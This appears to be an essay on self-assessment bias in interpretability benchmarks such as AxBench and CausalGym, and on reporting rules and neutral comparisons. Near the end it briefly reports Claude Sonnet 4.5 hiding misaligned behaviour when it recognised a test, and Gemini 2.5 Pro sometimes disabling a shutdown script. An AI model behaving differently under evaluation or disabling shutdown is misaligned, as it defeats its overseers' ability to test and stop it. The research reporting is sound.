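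The benchmark has 29 tasks, almost all of them adapted from an existing collection of tests of English grammar. In one, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". To test a candidate direction, the researchers replace the component of one sentence's activations along that direction with the other sentence's. They measure how far this shifts the odds toward the other verb, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. DAS trains its direction to make the other verb more likely, which is almost exactly what the benchmark measures. The other methods never use the model's predictions.

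Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS might be powerful enough to force any output, so they added a control that kept the sentences but replaced the expected words with arbitrary ones. In a task about pronouns, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". No rule of grammar connects these words to the sentences, so success on the control reflects the power of DAS. They subtracted the effect on the control from the effect on the real task to get the adjusted scores below.

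| Pythia model | DAS, raw | Probe, raw | DiffMean, raw | DAS, adjusted | Probe, adjusted | DiffMean, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

(An adjusted score can exceed the raw one when a direction has a negative effect on the control.)

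On raw scores, DAS beat the probe by a wide margin on all nine models. After the adjustment, the probe beat DAS on every model with at least 160 million parameters, and DiffMean also beat DAS on the three largest. Arora and colleagues conclude that DAS's access to the model's outputs during training probably accounts for much of its advantage. They had also given the probe some help by reporting the better of two settings on all but the smallest models. In their abstract, they say only that DAS outperforms the other methods, and don't mention the control that changes the ranking.

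Outsiders have questioned DAS too. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that it can find illusory structure, and researchers including Wu and Potts replied that the structure is real. Potts has since described the remaining disagreement as philosophical, about whether a pathway matters if no ordinary input would activate it.

CausalGym and AxBench also rank linear probes and DiffMean in opposite orders, although neither team was promoting either method. Probes had a larger raw effect than DiffMean on every model in CausalGym, but DiffMean's steering score on AxBench was more than twice the probe's. All three CausalGym authors worked on AxBench, so different loyalties are unlikely to explain the reversal. The benchmarks use different models, and CausalGym exchanges values between paired sentences, while AxBench adds a vector to steer a long answer. Such choices can change how methods rank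 even when nobody has a stake in the result.

### How new methods fare in later comparisons

Computational biologists have measured this problem more directly than interpretability researchers have. Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011) recounts a genomics meeting where every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own method first and Bowtie second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie, a program that matches short stretches of DNA to a reference sequence, was probably the best. By the same reasoning, AxBench is better evidence for prompting, which its authors had no stake in, than for its own method, ReFT-r1.

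Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods and found none that presented a method as good but not the best. Most authors who reported the best performance used only one or two metrics. When authors used more than two, most methods did not rank first on all of them.

A perfect record of wins does not by itself prove bias, because researchers may not publish methods that lose. Peters, Brenner and colleagues (2018) write in *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place* that essentially every paper that introduces a method claims that it outperforms all others, and that these claims cannot all be correct. However, they could all be correct if each new method improved on its predecessors. Testing that requires checking how the same pairs of methods compare in later papers.

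Buchka and colleagues did this for methods that clean up the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. They identified 27 relevant studies and looked for pairs of methods compared first by the newer method's inventors and later by other researchers. They counted a later comparison as neutral if its authors had invented neither method, even if they were introducing a third. Authors introducing a third method want it to win, but have no obvious reason to favor either of the other two. The table shows how often the newer method did better, with a tie counting as half a win.

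| What they counted | Papers introducing the newer method | Later neutral comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking in a paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Individual tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

The newer methods still won more than half of the neutral comparisons, so the field was making progress. But their win rate was 30 percentage points lower than in the introducing comparisons for overall rankings, and 22 points lower for individual tests. Progress cannot explain the drop, because the introducing and neutral comparisons cover the same pairs of methods. If each introducing comparison had an independent 64.3% chance of a win, the chance of at least 18 wins in 19 would be about 0.3%. That figure overstates the evidence, since several pairs can come from the same paper. Buchka and colleagues calculated no confidence intervals for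 this reason.

Part of the fall would occur even if every researcher were honest and careful. A method that does well by luck in its first test is more likely to be published, and that luck will not carry over to the next test. The researchers who ran the survey also did not search the literature systematically, and the person who judged the results knew which papers were neutral and expected new methods to look better in the papers introducing them. The survey counted only wins and losses, so a tiny advantage had the same weight as a large one.

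The later comparisons may have erred in the opposite direction. Outsiders have no stake in which method wins, but they may lack the skill or time to get the best out of each one. *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability* surveyed 62 benchmarks of software for analysing individual cells. In more than 60% of them, the authors had no involvement in any of the methods tested, but 66% of the benchmarks used only default settings.

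In a thesis on benchmark studies, Sauer examines these explanations by testing two methods, each on the other's original benchmark set-up. If a method does well only on its inventors' tasks, the choice of tasks may explain its success. If it does worse even on those tasks when someone else runs it, the inventors' expertise or optimism is a more likely cause. Interpretability researchers could do the same by running MDAS on AxBench's tasks and ReFT-r1 on RAVEL's.

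### Credit, money and commitment

The conflict of interest in all these cases comes from authorship. Inventors gain citations, reputation and sometimes jobs when others adopt their method. Readers can easily spot this interest by comparing the names on the benchmark with those on the methods. The benchmark itself also creates an interest, because a surprising ranking attracts attention. AxBench stood to gain attention from a striking result against SAEs even if it had never proposed ReFT-r1.

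A financial interest is different and harder to see from the list of authors. A company that sold a steering tool built on SAEs could lose customers if prompting worked better, and employees who owned its shares could lose money. Wu and colleagues acknowledge grants from Open Philanthropy. A grant can influence which questions researchers ask, but it does not pay more if ReFT-r1 wins. Anthropic sells access to Claude, but Golden Gate Claude was only a short demonstration, so the company's interest in the success of SAEs was probably more about its research reputation than about selling steered models.

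Commitment to a research programme can influence people who have neither invented a method nor invested in one. Someone who has spent years on SAEs may regard steering as a poor test of them, even if it seems the obvious test to a researcher who has long worked on causal interventions. Both can be sincere, and a disclosure form wouldn't reveal these views.

Potts's 2026 comments on AxBench show that someone who helps build a benchmark can also be committed to defending benchmarks. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn had argued that a young field needs room to explore without fixed metrics. Potts replied that the team had made AxBench in a few months on a very small budget, and that Anthropic could produce a new variant every week without noticing the cost. Potts shared their worry that benchmarks encourage people to refine old ideas, but thought that a field without benchmarks gives even more attention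 to groups that already have it. In Potts's view, an unusual idea is likely to get a hearing if it does well on a shared test. Potts, who admitted to some sour grapes, thought Anthropic's ideas get a hearing anyway, while most other groups have to earn one through results such as AxBench's.

The argument is plausible, and AxBench supports it, since a university group with a cheap test drew several detailed replies. But if a small group needs a benchmark result to be heard, it also has a strong reason to build a benchmark on which it gets one. Potts has an intellectual commitment as well as an author's stake, because he has worked for years on causal methods and thinks the field converged on SAEs before there was enough experimental evidence for them.

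According to Potts, most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticise SAEs. The Google DeepMind probing study came from such insiders. The company had paid for GemmaScope, which Potts estimates would cost between $210,000 and $350,000 in computing time to train at cloud prices. Its researchers had good reason to hope that SAEs would work, but they published a negative result. Evidence against its authors' interests deserves extra weight, though a team moving on to other work also has a reason to publish evidence that justifies the move.

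Whether a comparison is neutral therefore depends on which of these interests count. Buchka and colleagues checked whether a later study's authors had invented either method, and acknowledge that they could not know about personal feelings or connections. By their standard, CausalGym's comparison of DAS with linear probes is not neutral, because its co-author Potts helped invent DAS. The same comparison would count as neutral if its three authors were enthusiastic about DAS but had not helped invent it.

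## Reporting rules and independent comparisons

Even researchers with no stake in any method must choose datasets and metrics, and those choices alone can put almost any method near the top. *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (Sauer, 2025) reports an experiment that reused an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival from several kinds of molecular data. Sauer's team varied the datasets, the performance measure, how missing scores were handled and how scores were combined into a ranking, which gave 288 combinations. Almost every method could reach nearly every rank under some combination, and most could still reach a good rank when the team optimised only one choice at a time.

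Reporting rules limit selective task reporting and the use of weak baselines, or make them visible. They won't stop anyone determined to cheat, but they can still help because researchers who publish a flattering comparison have usually misled themselves first.

### Complete suites and plans made in advance

Researchers who use a task suite can report every task in it or give a reason for each omission. This rule targets selective task reporting and requires little beyond computing time. The paper on combining several SAEs already gave a reason for leaving out one SAEBench metric.

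The rule doesn't cover the choice of suite, layers or random seeds. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 dubious practices and cites a gain of 1.82% on an image-recognition test that came only from keeping the best of 10,000 seeds. Complete reporting can also keep bad metrics in use. On SAEBench it would require SCR and TPP, which Chanin wants researchers to drop, so unreliability has to count as a valid reason for omitting a metric. Leech and colleagues also point out that supplementary material can run to hundreds of pages, which few people can analyse sensibly. A complete table therefore needs a summary that the researchers can't choose after seeing the results, such as the plain average over all tasks.

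Preregistration goes further by having researchers publish a plan before they run the comparison. The plan names the tasks, metrics, layers and method of averaging, and the researchers later explain any departure from it. Leech and colleagues argue that this suits evaluation better than model design, which they consider too chaotic to plan. Sauer suggests writing down a rule where a fixed decision would be unwise. For example, researchers testing a steering method might plan to drop any concept that already appears in more than half of the unsteered model's answers.

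Preregistration plans take time to write, and few templates exist. They also don't stop researchers from choosing favorable tasks, because researchers can often guess which tasks will suit their method. For example, someone who has spent months developing a vector on sarcasm can preregister a test on sarcasm. Sauer proposes treating the comparison like a test set, so that researchers finish the method first and then evaluate it in a set-up that another team designed.

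Blinding helps with unplanned decisions. One researcher replaces the methods' names with letters, and another analyses the scores without knowing which method is whose. Someone else then has to investigate crashes and missing values. Blinding would be less effective when people read the steered outputs, because a steering vector that is too strong causes recognisable repetition.

None of this changes the incentive to show that a new method beats existing ones. Makino and colleagues, who had developed a method for analysing gene activity, admitted in a 2023 preprint that they had claimed high performance because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". They removed the remark from the published version. Registered reports address this incentive directly because a journal accepts or rejects a study based on its question and design, before anyone knows the results. However,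 the format delays the start of a study and is a poor fit for a method that is still changing every week.

### Equal tuning and fresh baselines

Leech and colleagues say that researchers should tune the baselines and their own method a "similar amount", but concede that this is hard to define. Two methods can be tuned equally by one measure, such as computing time, and unequally by another, such as the number of settings tried or hours of work. For steering, the number of scored trial answers may be the most practical measure. Jørgensen and Hansen's search for a steering factor used 400 answers per feature, which would be enough to test 20 prompts on 20 instructions each.

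An equal budget doesn't count the months spent designing the new method. It also doesn't require identical settings. A prompt can work well on one model and badly on another, so using the same one everywhere isn't necessarily fair. But letting researchers vary the prompt gives them one more thing to choose after seeing the scores. They can avoid this by choosing the prompt on a separate set of instructions, as they would a steering factor.

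Rerunning baselines puts every method under the same conditions, whereas copied scores may come from a different judge, task list or tuning procedure. Leech and colleagues report that the language model Llama 65B scored about 30% lower on a popular knowledge test under one evaluation program than under two others, because the programs formatted the questions slightly differently. Rerunning a baseline requires its code, and some public repositories contain only placeholder files.

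Some baselines take much more work to run than others. Prompting on one AxBench concept list takes 2,500 test answers and no training, whereas a fine-tuning baseline needs a training run for each concept. Researchers can reduce the work by rerunning just one baseline and checking whether it matches the published score, as Bao and colleagues did for prompting on Gemma-2-9B. But they can also rerun a baseline badly, so if the new score is lower than the published one under the same conditions, they should report both and explain the difference.

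Comparing methods takes a lot of researchers' time, which coding agents could reduce. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, lists as one of the field's successes that researchers had systematised some investigations enough for agents to carry them out. If an agent can install a rival method's code and run it overnight, researchers have less excuse for leaving out that baseline. But the agent can also try 50 versions of the new method and keep the best, which makes equal budgets and complete logs more important.

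Inviting the inventors of a rival method to tune it makes up for unequal expertise. AxBench did something like this by asking Neel Nanda for advice on SAE features. Such invitations can delay a paper for weeks, and the inventors may decline. They also help complicated methods more than simple ones such as prompting, which has no inventor to tune the prompt or object to a careless one. Sauer notes that people who know a method well also tend to favour it, and recommends teams whose members have different preferences. Members could then tune the methods they prefer while somebody else chooses the tasks.

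### Neutral comparisons

Anne-Laure Boulesteix, a statistician who later supervised Sauer's dissertation, has long argued that method papers cannot settle which method is best. In 2012, hundreds of papers over twelve years had introduced ways of classifying patients from gene activity, and almost all claimed to beat the existing ones. Boulesteix and Eugster (2012), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, compared this with a world in which medical journals publish small early trials of new drugs but refuse the large later ones. They proposed three conditions for a neutral comparison:

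- The main purpose of the article is the comparison, not a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral.
- They choose the metrics, methods and datasets in a rational way.

Neutrality is a matter of degree. Someone who published a new method six months ago is less neutral than someone who has used several of the methods as a consultant. For the third condition, Boulesteix and Eugster suggest setting a criterion, such as use in at least three real studies, and picking more or less at random among the methods that meet it. A steering comparison designed this way would almost certainly include prompting.

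When a paper introduces a new method, Buchka and colleagues counted its comparisons among the rival methods as neutral. Boulesteix and Eugster are more cautious, because the paper's authors will have given most of their attention to the new method and may have underestimated all the others.

Neutral comparisons also provide a way to report failures. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams that have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. One sees an improvement by luck, and another adjusts the method until it does well on the available data, so readers see only two successes. Journals can't publish every failed idea separately, but a large comparison could include the idea and report that it did no better than existing methods.

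The main drawback of independent comparisons is that they take months of work that earns little credit. Neutral researchers also usually apply every method in the same standard way, which can disadvantage a method that needs judgement. When Boulesteix and Eugster wrote, comparisons often used no more than 10 to 15 datasets, which they thought too few given how much rankings change between datasets. In steering, the comparison of 23 methods by Yang and colleagues comes close to the form Boulesteix and Eugster describe.

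There is less evidence that these remedies work than that they are needed. Sauer's team tested four new methods, two for finding cancer subtypes and two for finding genes whose activity differs between groups. They tested each method in the set-up designed by its rival's inventors, and three of the four did worse than in their own papers. This is expected if inventors choose favourable set-ups, but chance could also explain it, since at least three of four would do worse 31% of the time if each were equally likely to do better or worse. A rival's set-up may also address a slightly different problem.

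The experiment with 288 combinations gives firmer support to including many datasets in a comparison, which makes the choice of datasets matter less. Sauer bases the case for advance plans and blinding on how bias arises and on practice in fields such as clinical trials. Sauer's own additions, including a map that places each method closest to the combinations of choices that favour it, still need testing in practice.

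### Three proposals for interpretability

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues proposed a minimum reporting checklist for automated interpretability scores, which vary more with the evaluation procedure than with the SAE. Researchers would report the collection of texts, the number of example texts and how they selected them, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the feature labels, and at least one measure of stability.

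For the last entry, researchers repeat the evaluation with one thing changed, by default the random draw. The scores pass if at least half of their variance reflects stable differences between features, and if the lists of top features from different runs overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Each repeat requires another evaluation. Checking whether the runs produce similar labels would take less work, but van der Ben and colleagues found that labels stay similar even when scores change a lot.

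Their own scores fail this check. Across random draws, the highest value for any of their four metrics on either model was 0.35, below the 0.5 threshold. Failing doesn't rule out comparing average scores, which vary less. The checklist omits the model that scores the labels, although van der Ben and colleagues name it as another source of variation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper's equivalent for AI is a language model with random weights. Such a model's activations still carry some information about which words a sentence contains. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe on these activations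 predicted with better than trivial accuracy whether each review was positive.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole method again on systems that can't contain the supposed mechanism. Besides random weights, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise one block of the network or rotate the activations at random. If they do this *B* times, the *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random runs that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

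Twenty random runs are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the real model beats all of them (1/21 ≈ 0.048). This takes little compute for a probe. But if every random network needs its own SAE, 20 SAEs would take 240 GPU-hours, at the 12 GPU-hours that Korznikov and colleagues used for each. Rotating the activations needs no more than one run of the model.

This test catches methods that find structure in anything. It can't show that a method is useful, because a vector may easily outperform a random network and still do worse than a prompt. An explanation can also pass the test without being the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that several incompatible explanations often fit the same model equally well, and asks researchers to report all of them instead of picking one.

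In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticise comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". If a paper uses an SAE to steer a model to refuse harmful requests, they ask whether a targeted prompt or a small LoRA adapter would have done better. Their checklist also covers whether the models and data are realistic, whether results hold across models and seeds, and whether the method damages unrelated abilities.

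Orgad and colleagues' checklist counts beating prompting and fine-tuning as a sign of success. This could backfire, because a researcher who needs to beat a prompt has a reason to write a poor one, and the checklist sets no standard for how well baselines must be tuned. A safer rule would require the comparison whichever method does better. Reviewers would also have to change. Orgad and colleagues complain that reviewers reward new techniques and may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering.

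### A results table for steering papers

A steering paper could cover the most important of these points in one small table. The table below is an example for *SAEs Are Good for Steering* by Arad and colleagues, using their results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

| What to report | SAE with the strictest filter | Prompting, ReFT-r1 and LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Steering score (0–2) | 0.546 | 1.075, 0.630 and 0.602 |
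| Concepts on the original list | 500 | 500 |
| Concepts included in the score | only those whose feature passed the filter | all 500 |
| Score on the whole list | 0.293, without the filter | 1.075, 0.630 and 0.602 |
| Origin of the score | new run | copied from AxBench |
| Judge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
| Order of averaging | ratings averaged over answers, then combined | ratings combined for each answer, then averaged |
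| Settings compared | no filter and four thresholds | one prompt per concept; others as tuned for AxBench |

The other rows show that the scores in the first row are not comparable, so the similar scores do not establish that filtering brings an SAE close to ReFT-r1 and LoRA. Making them comparable would require generating and judging at most 7,500 test answers (five per concept for each of three baselines, across 500 concepts), plus any new tuning.

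New papers could usefully add two rows to the table, one for the standard error of each score and one for the model's accuracy on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, with and without steering. A paper that claims to have found how the model represents a concept also needs a comparison with a random vector of the same length, tuned in the same way. The table can't show which concepts the researchers tried and abandoned before they settled on the list. It also can't show whether the prompts were good, so the prompts belong in an appendix.

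### How strict the rules should be

Olah and Jermyn make the best-known case against strict rules in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, published by Anthropic in March 2024. They argue that mature sciences can rely on standard measurements because researchers know what those measurements mean. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether "feature" is the right concept. A single number can also leave out almost everything of interest. In Anscombe's quartet, for example, four small datasets have the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look very different when plotted.

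Olah and Jermyn think some papers define a metric, assert that it captures an important property, and measure it carefully without establishing that it captures that property. They include themselves in this criticism. A change to SAE training had looked promising on their summary statistics, but when they inspected the features, they saw that the statistics were misleading. Korznikov and colleagues' finding that a collapsed SAE scored almost as well on editing as a trained one supports this criticism.

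Their alternative test is to look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. Selective reporting does not weaken this kind of claim, because one clear case is enough to prove that cells exist.

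Method papers usually make a different kind of claim, about whether one method is better than another or how often it works. Hooke's drawings could not show either of these things about a microscope, and the unreported specimens matter for both. Even when a paper claims only that a structure exists, the structure may come from something other than the model. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image influenced a model but can look impressive because they mostly copy the image's outlines. Running the method on a random network is a good way to check for this, so the test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fits their approach better than its statistical language suggests. That paper and Orgad and colleagues both make allowances for exploratory work.

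Potts, who began in linguistics, is sympathetic but worries that a field can stay exploratory forever. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism, an approach to grammar, as a "program" in 1995, and linguists still joke that it hasn't become a theory. Potts argues that without benchmarks, ideas get attention based on fashion and prominence. Potts had already called the rush to SAEs premature in August 2024.

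But by Potts's own account, it took criticism from insiders to change the field's mind, so benchmarks alone were not enough to overcome prominence. Benchmarks gave outsiders evidence to cite, but insiders still determined when the field took that evidence seriously.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of those insiders, regrets having judged its SAEs in 2024 mainly by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The episode led the team to recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, simple steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something new only after these have failed.

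The post gives two examples. In the first, Anthropic's safety tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, and the team never needed to examine its activations.

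These two successes were picked by people who favour the approach, so they don't show how often simple methods are enough. In the post, Google DeepMind considers baselines crucial when a project's contribution is a method, but when the contribution is understanding, it asks for a prediction that could have turned out wrong. The post also reports that Jack Lindsey, whose team did the Sonnet work at Anthropic, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not much help along the way. It attributes that team's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers can't count on.

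Trying simple methods first also changes the incentives of whoever tunes the baseline. A researcher who only has a problem to solve hopes the prompt will work, and will probably write a better one than a researcher who already has a new method to publish and hopes the prompt will fail.
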